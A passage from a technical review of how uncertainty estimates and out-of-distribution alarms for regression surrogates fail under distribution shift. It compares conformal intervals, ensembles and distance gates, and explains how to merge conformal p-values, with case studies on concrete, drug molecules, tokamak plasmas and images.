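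The poor predictions may still have helped choose experiments. In the first batch of 14 catalysts that Feng and colleagues selected, six were from the best quarter of the 56, compared with an expected 3.5 for random picks. This is weak evidence, because random picks would include six or more about one time in twelve.

### How often the infinite interval gave a warning

Weighted conformal prediction was the only method in Lawal and colleagues' comparison that could abstain. Under hard shift, it abstained on an average of 85% of target cases across the datasets. The results for individual datasets show that abstention worked as an alarm only some of the time.

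| Dataset | Abstained, random split | Abstained, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage of answered cases, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1% | 26% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Glazed buildings | 0% | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht hulls | 31% | 76% | 100% | – |
| Ship's gas turbine | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Aircraft engines | 0% | 1% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air sensor | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

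On the five datasets with inputs beyond the source range, the alarm almost always went off, and on four of them it hardly ever went off for ordinary cases. This was the best result of any warning signal in the benchmark, though the method was given the whole batch of target inputs in advance.

On the yacht data, the method gave infinite intervals to nearly a third of the ordinary cases, even though nothing had shifted. The training set had only 154 hulls, and the method set aside a fifth of them for calibration. After weighting, the effective sample size was 19, the minimum for a finite 95% interval. Under soft shift, the effective sample size was 7 for the yachts, 12 for the buildings and 38 for concrete, the three datasets with frequent abstentions. On datasets where it exceeded 120, the method abstained on at most 1% of cases. Exact weights did not reduce abstentions. On the six datasets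 where Lawal and colleagues could compute them, the method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights.

A finite interval also did not guarantee that a case was safe. The method gave finite intervals for 3% of the old concrete specimens, and those intervals contained the true value only two thirds of the time. This coverage estimate is rough because it comes from about eight specimens per run, but it is far below 95%.

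### Familiar inputs with a changed relation

On the winter air sensor dataset, the two versions of the Gaussian process had the lowest coverage, at 0.71 and 0.72, although they had the highest mean coverage under hard shift. Their intervals widen when inputs are far from the training data, but almost all winter readings stayed within the earlier ranges. From December to March, monthly coverage was between 0.77 and 0.84 for the deep ensemble and between 0.86 and 0.93 for conformalised quantile regression.

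The drop appeared in the first month and persisted. On held-out hours before December, these methods had covered between 93% and 97% of readings, so testing on the autumn data would not have revealed the problem.

Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of the winter readings because winter changed how often different combinations of inputs occurred, which the classifier behind the weights can detect. The changed relation between inputs and output would not have caused these abstentions by itself, since it leaves no trace in the inputs. Coverage on the answered cases was good, at 0.95, but was not guaranteed.

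Across the 11 other methods, coverage averaged 0.81 on the aircraft engines and the air sensor, much better than the 0.46 for inputs beyond the source range. This does not show that the methods handle changed relations well in general, because there were only two such datasets and their typical errors grew only 1.4-fold and 2-fold. A larger change in the relation between inputs and outputs would have made predictions worse without making the inputs look any more unusual.

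### Calibration and tuning that did not transfer

Conformal intervals can also fail without any shift, if the calibration cases are too close to the training cases. The engine data contain many rows per engine, one for each flight. In the main benchmark, Lawal and colleagues kept each engine's rows together, so the calibration engines were new to the model. They then repeated the test with calibration rows drawn at random, so rows from the same engine could appear in both the training and calibration sets.

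Split conformal prediction covered 96% of the rows from new engines when it was calibrated on whole engines held out from training. When it was calibrated on random rows, it covered 90%, and its intervals were about a quarter narrower. With rows grouped by how many flights the engine had left, the switch to random rows lowered coverage in the worst group from 90% to 78%. The calibration errors on random rows were too small because a model predicts rows more easily for engines it has already seen. The same problem could arise with concrete specimens from one batch or repeated readings from one sensor.

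The rule is to split the data by the unit that will be new when the model is used. Breaking this rule makes the intervals look more precise than the correct ones, so readers can't detect the mistake from the intervals alone.

Tuning on source data improved the intervals for ordinary cases and under soft shift but gave no consistent benefit under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues compared the improvement in Winkler score on source validation data with the improvement on test data, across eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds. The rank correlation between the two was 0.33 for the random split, 0.40 for the soft shift and 0.04 for the hard shift. Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59%, 58% and 49% of comparisons, respectively.

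Although the average was almost zero, individual effects were large in both directions. Choosing a kernel on source data made the conformal Gaussian process's score 419% worse on the ship's turbine and 60% better on the glazed buildings. These results show the gap within a model class in practice. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting several kernels or architectures where extrapolation is likely. Their results support this, although the comparison included only three kernels and eight random settings for most other methods.

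### Out-of-distribution scores on synthetic and real images

Gustafsson and colleagues tested an out-of-distribution score on its own, which Lawal and colleagues did not. They withheld the network's prediction when the score marked an image as unusual. To compute the score, they fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the network's internal features on the training images, then took the density of a new image's features under that mixture. The threshold accepted 95% of held-out source images. The next table compares the coverage of 90% intervals before and after predictions were withheld. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other three, which are averages over five networks.

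| Task and shift | Coverage, all images | Share accepted | Coverage, accepted images | Coverage, refused images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cells, counts beyond the training range | 0.54 | 54% | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic chairs, angles beyond the training range | 0.62 | 66% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Heart volume, another stage of the heartbeat | 0.73 | 71% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 0.80 | 85% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
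| Buildings from the air, American cities to rural Austria | 0.70 | 65% | 0.77 | 0.57 |

On the synthetic images, the score separated good predictions from bad ones almost perfectly. About half of the cell images had counts within the training range, and the network accepted 54% of them. On the heart images, the network rejected 29%, but the intervals would have contained the true value for 68% of the rejected images, only slightly less than the 75% for accepted images. Most rejections were therefore false alarms, and the network accepted most of the images whose intervals missed the true value.

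Gustafsson and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but suggest that real images may need a better density model. The design of the synthetic tests probably contributed too. They changed only the quantity to be predicted, such as the number of cells, so an image looked unusual exactly when the network had never learned its answer. Real images also differ in lighting, equipment and background. Such harmless differences would explain the false alarms, and feature collapse would explain the misses, but both explanations are guesses.

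The choice of score also mattered. On the aerial photographs, Gustafsson and colleagues tried rejecting images based on their distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space, which reduced the intervals' coverage of the remaining images from 0.70 to 0.65. The published averages imply that the intervals would have covered more than 90% of the rejected images, so on this dataset the score rejected the wrong images.

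A distance-based signal worked much better on fluid-flow surrogates, though under easier conditions. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on the swirling flow behind a cylinder. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it, and a second network predicts how those numbers change over time. The unusual data were flow from a region farther from the cylinder, smooth flow between two moving plates, and random numbers. A Gaussian process on the compressed data separated each of these from ordinary flow with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

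Ebert and colleagues used membership labels, and they note that the Gaussian process may flag flows that the surrogate would predict well, such as the simple flow between plates. They also chose the Gaussian process's length scale for how well it separated the unusual data, which an engineer would not have before deployment. The near-perfect AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the signal would detect bad predictions in a new setting.

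### Ensemble disagreement: a good ranking on the wrong scale

Results for ensemble disagreement vary the most, from the best signal in a comparison to one barely better than chance. In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) ranked it first among eight techniques, which they applied to seven kinds of regression model on five public datasets. For each technique, they accepted test cases from most to least trusted and recorded the share accepted before the average error rose above a low threshold.

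The average share of cases accepted was 62% using the standard deviation of an ensemble, 48% using leverage (a relative of the Mahalanobis distance), and 46% using the distance to the fifth-nearest training point. The order varied between datasets. On Californian house prices, the share was 68% using leverage and 48% using the ensemble. When a Bayesian neural network provided both the predictions and their uncertainties, the average was 68%, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because the predictions came from a different model.

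Khurshid and colleagues' second criterion, based on the area between a smoothed error curve and the average error, is less informative because it counts deviations in both directions. A measure that ranked all cases in exactly the wrong order would get the same score as a perfect one. More importantly, they split all five datasets at random, so their ranking shows which signal best finds the larger errors among ordinary cases but provides no evidence about extrapolation.

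In the hard-shift tests across Lawal and colleagues' datasets, the median rank correlation between the width of the deep ensemble's intervals and the size of its errors was 0.65. The members therefore tended to disagree more where the predictions were worse, even outside the training data. Yet the 95% intervals covered only 60% of the outcomes, because the disagreement grew much less than the errors. If every error were five times the size expected from the spread, the ranking would be perfect, but most intervals would still miss the outcome. An engineer could use such an ensemble to decide which predictions to check first, but not which ones are accurate enough to use. Multiplying the widths by a larger factor might correct the coverage, but Lawal and colleagues did not test this, and the right factor would depend on errors in the new setting.

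When Gustafsson and colleagues refused the images on which an ensemble disagreed most, coverage fell on four of the ten shifted datasets. On the heart images it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. This is most likely because the ensemble's intervals already widen where its members disagree, so the refused images had the widest intervals, which often contained the truth despite larger errors. Refusing them may have reduced the average error even though it lowered coverage, so this result does not settle how well disagreement ranks errors. It does show that using disagreement both to set interval widths and to refuse images can make the accepted intervals less reliable.

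In the flow surrogate, the result depended on how Ebert and colleagues built the ensemble. Six autoencoders alone separated the three kinds of unusual flow from ordinary flow with AUROCs of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. Adding the networks that predict changes over time lowered the AUROCs to 0.54, 0.57 and 0.72. These networks had all been trained on compressed data from a single autoencoder, but most were then paired with a different one, whose compressed values had different meanings. The ensemble members therefore disagreed on ordinary flows too. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each pair together would largely solve this, so the failure seems to come more from how the ensemble was assembled than from using disagreement as a signal.

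Substitutes that take less compute than an ensemble did worse, even on the autoencoder alone. Dropout had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65, but it switched off only one unit in a thousand, so its members hardly differed. The Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread of possible networks from the curvature of the loss around a single one, had an AUROC of 0.004 for the flow between plates. It gave nearly all of these flows lower uncertainty than ordinary flow. Ebert and colleagues had limited it to at most 30 weights in the last layer to save time, which may partly explain the result.

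### Which condition defeated which signal

Several of the results conflict because the researchers asked different questions. Ensemble disagreement often ranks errors well, but the coverage of its intervals depends on the scale of the disagreement. A Gaussian process can detect a new dataset perfectly and still fail to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Other results differ because some shifts were more severe. The carbon ensembles of Kurniawan and colleagues failed under strong distortion, far beyond anything in a random split. The counts below cover only the tests that researchers chose to run, so they do not estimate how often each failure occurs in practice.

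| Condition | Signal that failed | How often | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs beyond the range of one variable | Finite 95% intervals | Mean coverage of 0.46 across 11 methods and five datasets | Concrete, buildings, power plant, yachts, ship's turbine (Lawal and colleagues) |
| Inputs beyond the last split of the trees | Tree-based intervals, with or without conformal calibration | Coverage of at most 0.04 for all five methods on at least two of five datasets | Buildings, yachts (Lawal and colleagues) |
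| Few relevant calibration cases | Weighted conformal prediction, through false alarms | Frequent abstention in three of seven soft-shift tests and one of seven unshifted tests | Concrete, buildings, yachts (Lawal and colleagues) |
| Changed relation with familiar inputs | Gaussian process and ensemble intervals | Every month from December to March in the one field test | Air sensor (Lawal and colleagues) |
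| Calibration rows from engines used in training | Conformal intervals | All four methods lost coverage | Aircraft engines (Lawal and colleagues) |
| Images from new places, equipment or patients | Conformal 90% intervals | Coverage below 0.90 for all five methods on all six real datasets | Medical, satellite and aerial images (Gustafsson and colleagues) |
| The same image shifts | Density of network features | Coverage of accepted images still below 0.90 on all six real datasets | Medical, satellite and aerial images (Gustafsson and colleagues) |
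| Intervals that already widen with disagreement | Refusal by ensemble disagreement | Lower coverage on four of ten shifted datasets | Synthetic cells, heart, skin and satellite images (Gustafsson and colleagues) |
| Ensemble members assembled from mismatched parts | Ensemble disagreement | AUROC between 0.54 and 0.72 in all three tests | Fluid flows (Ebert and colleagues) |
| Strong distortion far outside the data | Ensemble disagreement | Spread levelled off or fell for all four ensembles and all three materials | Carbon crystals (Kurniawan and colleagues) |
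| Very poor predictions inside very wide intervals | Coverage as a sign of reliability | One of two catalyst tasks | Water-splitting catalysts (Feng and colleagues) |

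## Combining separate alarms into one decision

A user with several signals still has to decide whether to rely on each prediction or run the slow simulation or experiment instead. The simplest approach is to give each signal its own threshold and count the alarms. An any-of rule flags a prediction if at least one signal exceeds its threshold, while an all-of rule flags it only if every signal does.

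### Counting alarms

Suppose $K$ alarms are independent on ordinary inputs and each has a false-alarm rate of $f$. The combined false-alarm rates are then

$$\text{any-of: } 1-(1-f)^K, \qquad \text{all-of: } f^K.$$

Three alarms at 5% each give 14% under the any-of rule and about one in 8,000 under the all-of rule.

The next table adds detection rates, assuming three independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and extrapolation that raises each affected score by 2 on average. In the last column, extrapolation raises only one of the three scores.

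| Rule | False alarms | Detected if all three scores rise | Detected if only one score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm at 5% | 5% | 64% | 64% with the right alarm, 5% with a wrong one |
| Any of three at 5% | 14% | 95% | 67% |
| At least two of three at 5% | 0.7% | 70% | 6% |
| All three at 5% | 0.01% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Any of three at 1.7% | 4.9% | 83% | 47% |

Requiring two alarms beats a single alarm on both counts if all three scores rise, but detects almost nothing if only one does. Since the signals often miss different failures, the one-score case in the last column is more relevant to extrapolation. In that case, an any-of rule with stricter thresholds limits the loss from relying on the wrong alarm. Its detection rate is 17 percentage points lower than that of the right alarm alone, and 42 points higher than that of a wrong one.

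Real alarms are rarely independent. An ordinary specimen near the edge of the data tends to have both a large distance and a large ensemble spread, so the two alarms often go off together. If the dependence is unknown, three alarms that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can have a combined rate anywhere from 5% to 15% under the any-of rule, and from 0% to 5% under the all-of rule. Setting each alarm's rate to a third of the intended 5%, or about 1.7%, keeps the any-of rate at or below 5% whatever the dependence.

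### One scale for unlike scores

Counting alarms ignores how close each score came to its threshold. Three scores just below their thresholds count the same as three typical ones. Adding the scores would use this information, but a distance in standard deviations and a spread in megapascals have no common unit. Conformal p-values provide one. For a score $s$ that is larger for more unusual cases, and $n$ calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

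$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 young concrete specimens. If three of them are at least as far from the training data as a new specimen, the p-value for distance is 4/100, or 0.04. If the ensemble disagrees at least as much on nine of them as on the new one, the p-value for spread is 0.10. Both p-values are unitless, and a small value means "unusual" for either signal. An ordinary new case has a p-value of 0.05 or less for a given signal at most 5% of the time, by the rank argument behind split conformal prediction.

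Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) point out in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* that the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration cases is $1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration cases, a specimen slightly beyond all of them and one a hundred times as far away both get 0.01. This limit matters more when there are several signals. If three alarms split a 5% false-alarm rate equally, none can go off with fewer than 59 calibration cases. For an overall rate of 1%, the minimum is 299.

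Like the coverage of conformal intervals, the 5% false-alarm rate holds only on average over calibration sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, illustrate this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 pictures of house numbers each. The actual false-alarm rate varied from set to set around the intended 10%, as a known formula predicts. The formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points for sets of that size, but 2.2 points for 99 cases and a 5% threshold. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which combines several scores through conformal p-values, states that such an averaged guarantee is not strong.

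### Merging the p-values

The concrete specimen has p-values of 0.04 for distance and 0.10 for spread. There are several ways to merge them into one.

Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of signals, which gives $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. This method is equivalent to the any-of rule, because the result is below 5% exactly when at least one of the two p-values is below 2.5%.

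The mean of two p-values is not a valid p-value. For example, the two might always add up to 0.10 on ordinary cases whenever either is below 0.10. Each would be below 0.10 in a tenth of cases, as it should be, but the mean would be 0.05 in those same cases. A valid p-value would be that low in at most a twentieth of cases. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cite an older proof that doubling the mean always corrects this and that no smaller factor works in general. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.10, the doubled mean is 0.14.

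Fisher's rule uses the product $q$ of the p-values. If two p-values are independent, the chance of a product of $q$ or less is

$$q\,(1-\ln q).$$

For the specimen, $q = 0.004$ and the merged p-value is 0.026. This is smaller than either original p-value because two moderately unusual readings would rarely occur together by chance if they were independent.

Vovk and Wang also studied the geometric mean, which depends on the same product. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the geometric mean yields Fisher's rule if the p-values are independent. Without that assumption, the geometric mean of two p-values must be multiplied by 2, which gives 0.13 here, about five times the p-value obtained by assuming independence.

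The next table also includes Stouffer's rule, which converts each p-value to a z-score, sums the z-scores and divides by the square root of the number of p-values. The last column gives the actual false-alarm rate of an alarm set at 5% when the two signals always have the same p-value.

| Rule | 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.01 and 0.90 | False alarms if the signals always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.5% |
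| Twice the mean | 0.14 | 0.91 | 2.5% |
| Twice the geometric mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 2.5% |
| Fisher | 0.026 | 0.051 | 9.3% |
| Stouffer | 0.016 | 0.23 | 12% |

For the specimen, only Fisher's and Stouffer's rules raise an alarm at 5%. The second pair, 0.01 and 0.90, represents a case far from the training data where the ensemble's members agree closely. Only Bonferroni's rule raises an alarm at 5% for this pair, although Fisher's comes close. Twice the mean behaves much like an all-of rule, because with two signals it can't fall below 5% unless both p-values do. If a failure may leave one signal at its usual value, Bonferroni's rule is safer.

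### Why dependence breaks Fisher's rule

Fisher's rule counts each p-value as separate evidence, even if the second signal is only a copy of the first and adds no information. Two copies of 0.09 combine to give 0.047, which raises an alarm at the 5% level, although a single 0.09 would not. The false-alarm rate is 9.3% with two copies and 12% with three, instead of 5%. Distances and spreads are not exact copies, so the true rate for a real pair should lie between 5% and 9.3% in most cases, but the user cannot calculate it from the formula alone.

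The same problem arises when a user combines the p-values of many new cases to test whether a whole batch is unusual. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so if that set is unrepresentative by chance, it distorts them all. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that Fisher's rule gives too many false alarms in this situation. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

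Bonferroni's rule and the scaled means avoid this by allowing for the worst possible dependence between the signals, which makes them less sensitive. If the two signals always agree, these methods have a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of the intended 5%, so they miss cases that a correctly set alarm would detect.

### Calibrating the combined score

A user does not have to assume either independence or the worst case, because the calibration data already contain the actual dependence on ordinary inputs. The procedure is:

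1. Fit the model and compute the signals' settings on the training set.
2. On a second set of ordinary cases, decide how to combine the signals into one score, including any scales and weights.
3. Compute the combined score for every case in a third set, the calibration set.
4. For a new case, compute the combined score and find its conformal p-value among the calibration scores.

The combination can be a sum, a maximum, Fisher's product or any other function. If two signals are copies of each other, small products are as common among the calibration cases as among new ordinary cases, so the ranking corrects for the duplication. Step 4 only requires the combined scores of the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, a condition that *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023) describes as sufficient for a valid p-value.

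Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, applied this approach to photographs. Popular image detectors compute a dozen scores from rotated copies of a picture and add them up by rules of thumb. Reehorst and Schniter instead converted each score to a position $z$ on the normal curve, where negative values mean unusual, and derived a likelihood-ratio rule for adding them. A position below a small negative cut-off $-\varepsilon$ contributes $-z^2/2$ to the total, and any other position contributes $\varepsilon z + \varepsilon^2/2$. A low total raises the alarm. A very unusual score therefore lowers the total by half the square of its position. A very ordinary score can offset only a little of that, whereas under Stouffer's rule positions of −3 and 3 cancel completely.

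Reehorst and Schniter derive their rule by assuming that the scores are independent, though they don't expect this to be true. Because they calibrate the final score on held-out data, dependence between the scores can make the rule less sensitive but can't raise its average false-alarm rate. They report that the rule detected unusual images better than Fisher's, Bonferroni's and Stouffer's rules. Their tests labeled images by the collection they came from, so the rules may rank differently when the task is to detect large regression errors.

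The combination has to come from data outside the calibration set, for the same reason that calibration cases have to stay out of a model's training. In the extreme case, a combination that memorised the calibration cases could score them all at zero, and every new case with a positive score would set off the alarm. Splitting the data three ways leaves little for each part when labelled cases or simulations are scarce. However, if the signals are a distance and a spread, steps 2 to 4 need only unlabelled ordinary inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach examine another way to save data, which uses repeated resampling so that every case serves for both fitting and calibration. They acknowledge that the rank argument then no longer holds, and call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations.

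### Averaging four scores for drug molecules

An early test of plain averaging comes from Wang, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification in deep learning-based QSAR regression modeling*. QSAR models predict a molecule's properties from its structure, in this case how strongly it acts on a particular drug target. Wang and colleagues used 24 public datasets, one for each target, with between 203 and 5,207 molecules. For each split of the data they trained ten graph neural networks and computed four scores for every test molecule:

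- the noise variance that the networks themselves predict;
- the spread of the ten predictions;
- the distance to the nearest training molecule in the networks' last layer;
- the distance to the nearest training molecule by structural fingerprint, a list of the fragments a molecule contains.

They then ranked the test molecules by each score and averaged the four ranks with equal weights. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the size of the error, averaged over the datasets. In the random split, all molecules came from the same pool. In the second split, the test molecules came from structural clusters absent from training, while the validation molecules resembled the training ones. In the third, the validation and test molecules came from different clusters, all absent from training.

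| Score | Random split | New clusters in test | New clusters in validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 0.212 | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.142 |
| Distance in the last layer | 0.281 | 0.202 | 0.174 |
| Fingerprint distance | 0.161 | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Average of the four ranks | 0.314 | 0.240 | 0.211 |

Averaging improved on the best single score by 0.033, 0.038 and 0.037. The gain was about the same with and without new clusters, but proportionally larger with them (about 20% compared with 12%). A correlation of 0.24 is still weak. Measurement noise explains part of this, but a user who followed the averaged ranking would still accept many of the worst predictions.

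Fingerprint distance had the lowest correlation in every column, but it contributed the most to the average when the test clusters were new. In a weighted version of the average, dropping it lowered the correlation from 0.236 to 0.216, while dropping the predicted noise made no real difference. The other three scores all depend on the network's last layer and tend to rank molecules alike. Fingerprint distance is computed directly from the molecule's structure, so feature collapse does not affect it.

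Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to scores that had ranked validation errors well. This slightly lowered the correlation on all three splits when they combined ranks. It slightly raised the correlation when they combined scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to about the level reached by equally weighted ranks. These small differences suggest that an engineer with no labelled cases to spare loses little by averaging ranks with equal weights.

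An average of ranks orders predictions but does not estimate the size of their errors. Wang and colleagues therefore also fitted a weighted sum of the four scores to validation errors and derived 90% intervals from it. When only the test clusters were new, these intervals covered 83% of outcomes on average, compared with 78% for conformal intervals scaled by the ensemble spread. Coverage was within five percentage points of the 90% target on seven datasets for the weighted sum and on two for the conformal method. When the validation clusters were also new, coverage was that close on 17 datasets for both methods. Calibrating on unfamiliar molecules thus helped much more than adding signals, even though the calibration molecules came from different clusters than the test molecules.

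### Sending flagged plasmas to the physics code

In *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, Vakhshouri (2026) tested an any-of rule on surrogates for fusion research. The surrogates predict how fast instabilities grow at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Physics codes take minutes to hours for each configuration, while the surrogates take milliseconds. A company designing a new tokamak will mostly need predictions for plasmas unlike those in any existing training set.

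The main test used 38,879 simulated plasmas resembling those in JET, a European tokamak. Vakhshouri trained an ensemble of five networks on plasmas with low triangularity, which measures how D-shaped the cross-section is, and applied it to 11,664 plasmas with higher triangularity. The average error rose by 28%. The 90% conformal intervals contained the true value 90.1% of the time on held-out low-triangularity plasmas, but 85.3% of the time on the higher-triangularity ones. One alarm used the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and the other used the Mahalanobis distance from the training inputs. Vakhshouri set both thresholds at the 99th percentile of ordinary calibration cases before looking at any shifted data.

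The spread flagged only 2% of the shifted plasmas, but 92% of those had a true value outside the interval. The distance flagged 22%. The any-of rule flagged 22.7% of the shifted plasmas and 1.9% of ordinary ones, close to the 2% expected from two independent alarms that each have a 1% false-alarm rate. If a user sent all flagged plasmas to the physics code, the intervals would contain the true value for 92.5% of the rest.

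The published figures allow a rough estimate of each alarm's contribution. The intervals must have contained the true value for about 61% of the flagged plasmas, but the flags still included about 60% of all the misses. Adding the spread to the distance increased the share of plasmas flagged by less than about one percentage point, and the distance alone would probably have raised coverage to nearly 92%. A rule requiring all the alarms to fire would have flagged little more than 1% of the plasmas and left coverage at about 86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the distance, so the test is better evidence for refusing distant inputs than for combining alarms.

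The result itself also warrants caution. Vakhshouri registered most of the study's hypotheses in advance, but not this analysis, and labels it exploratory. Vakhshouri also works for dataquanta, the company that supported the study. Vakhshouri does disclose the study's failures, including an earlier claim that the spread had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the error. That figure came from an ensemble in which one network had not finished training. With all five networks fully trained, the correlation on ordinary cases was about zero.

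The any-of rule required far fewer simulations than weighted conformal prediction, which returned infinite intervals for 99.7% of the shifted plasmas. Recalibrating on 30 simulations of the new shape brought average coverage to 90.3% and let the user keep every prediction, but coverage depended on which 30 plasmas the user simulated. In the worst 5% of draws, it was 82% or lower.

Two smaller tests on plasmas from real machines support opposite conclusions. In one, the plasma came from DIII-D, an American tokamak. All 15 of the overall quantities that describe a plasma lay inside the training range, so a range check on them raised no alarm. The five networks in the ensemble disagreed, with a spread of 0.053 against a threshold of 0.030, because the plasma's pressure falls off much faster from the centre than in the training plasmas. An any-of rule that included the ensemble would therefore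 have flagged this plasma.

The other test used a surrogate whose training data covered essentially one plasma shape. Vakhshouri applied it to six real plasmas, three of which were in its training data. The ensemble's spread flagged only the three new ones. For one of these, from JET, the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the physics code gave 1.81. The distance flagged all six plasmas, so an any-of rule would have refused them all, and an all-of rule would have made the same decisions as the spread alone.

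Six plasmas are too few to measure an alarm's accuracy, but the reason for the difference applies to other models too. A rule that flags a case when any alarm goes off is useless if one alarm always goes off, and a rule that requires every alarm is useless if one almost never does. Before combining alarms, an engineer should check how often each one goes off on cases the model is known to handle well.

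### Checking the distance before believing the interval

The any-of and all-of rules treat the signals as interchangeable, although a distance and an interval measure different things. A gate uses them in order. The user first checks the distance to decide whether the interval is believable, and only then looks at how wide the interval is. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested such a gate on molecules. Syngenta, an agricultural chemicals company, funded the work and employs Marchese Robinson.

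Their gate measures how different two molecules are by the share of structural fragments they do not have in common. It works as follows:

1. For every training molecule, compute the average distance to its three nearest neighbours in the training set.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of these averages.
3. For a new molecule, compute the average distance to its three nearest training molecules.
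4. Place the molecule outside the domain if a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a probability of 5% or less for a distance at least this large.

For example, if the training averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the gate's cutoff is 0.56. Real distances may not follow a normal curve, so the actual rate can differ from the nominal 5%. On random test sets from the main regression data, the gate put between 0% and 16% of molecules outside the domain. Conformal p-values from held-out molecules would have kept the average rate at or below 5%.

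Hosni and colleagues built the intervals from random forests with a conformal correction, and repeated the procedure over 20 random splits of the molecules into training and calibration sets. They set the intervals to cover 68% of outcomes, the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the mean. The intervals were wider where the trees in a forest disagreed.

For the public regression data, Hosni and colleagues used 21 of the drug-target datasets that Wang and colleagues had used, divided into the same structural clusters. They trained on four fifths of the clusters and tested on the rest. Average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside in about 75% of the datasets. Inside the domain, it did not reach 68% in any dataset, but it came very close in several, including some where coverage outside was considerably lower. The gate therefore removed some of the worst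 intervals but did not fully restore the 68% guarantee.

Hosni and colleagues ran a second test on about 22,000 measurements from Syngenta of logP, which indicates how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. At each of four dates, they trained on all compounds measured up to then and tested on the next 231 to 341. Coverage was lower outside the domain at every date. Inside the domain, it was above 68% at two dates and very close to 68% at a third, while outside it never reached 68%. This result is more convincing than the first because the test split the data by date.

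In about a quarter of the public datasets, however, the intervals covered at least as many outcomes outside the domain as inside. At two of the four dates in the Syngenta data, the interval widths ranked the errors better outside the domain than inside. The gate put from none to 90% of the molecules from new clusters outside the domain, depending on the public dataset and test set, so in some projects it would have changed nothing and in others it would have left few intervals to use.

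Hosni and colleagues expect the reversed results to be due to chance. That is plausible for small groups of molecules, but they also found few significant results in the expected direction. After correction for the number of tests, none of the differences in coverage was significant in the public regression data, and only one of the four was significant in the Syngenta data.

Part of the reason may be how Hosni and colleagues merged p-values. Each comparison on the public data combined up to 25 runs, from five random seeds and five test sets, and the runs were not independent. They therefore used twice the mean p-value, which is valid under any dependence but is significant at 5% only if the mean is 0.025 or less. If 24 runs had p-values of 0.01 and one had 0.50, the merged value would be 0.059, just above the threshold. The lack of significance is thus only weak evidence against the gate.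 The direction of the results was consistent across most datasets, which is moderate evidence that the gate works on average.

The published gate could also use its calibration data better. Hosni and colleagues set the interval widths with all calibration molecules, including any that the gate would have rejected. Users could instead fix the gate beforehand and set the widths using only the calibration molecules that pass it. The conformal guarantee then applies to accepted cases as long as accepted calibration cases and accepted new cases are exchangeable. This assumption is weaker than exchangeability of all cases, because the gate may have removed the inputs that differ most. It still fails if new molecules that pass the gate have started to behave differently, or if they cluster where the model was always worse.

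## Building one signal into another, and learning to predict the error

A gate based on distance can reject an interval but can't widen it. A modeller can instead use one signal to set the width of an interval built from another, so that a case far from the training data, or one on which an ensemble disagrees, gets a wider interval. The modeller can also train a second model to predict the size of the error from all the signals at once.

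### Dividing the error by the spread

To build ensemble spread into a conformal interval, the modeller divides each calibration error by the spread at the same input. If $f(x)$ is the prediction and $s(x)$ the spread, the normalised score is

$$\frac{|y - f(x)|}{s(x)}.$$

Split conformal prediction then takes $\hat q$, the $k$-th smallest of these scores, and gives a new input the interval from $f(x) - \hat q\, s(x)$ to $f(x) + \hat q\, s(x)$. By the rank argument, any positive divisor fixed before calibration, even a bad one, gives the intended coverage on ordinary cases.

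Suppose half of the ordinary concrete specimens are 7 days old and half are 28 days old. The model's absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 MPa at 7 days, and between 0 and 6 MPa at 28 days. With a large calibration set, three possible divisors give these 90% intervals:

| Divisor | Value at 7, 28 and 90 days | $\hat q$ | Half-width at 7 and 28 days | Coverage at 7 and 28 days | Half-width at 90 days |
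|---|---|---|---|---|---|
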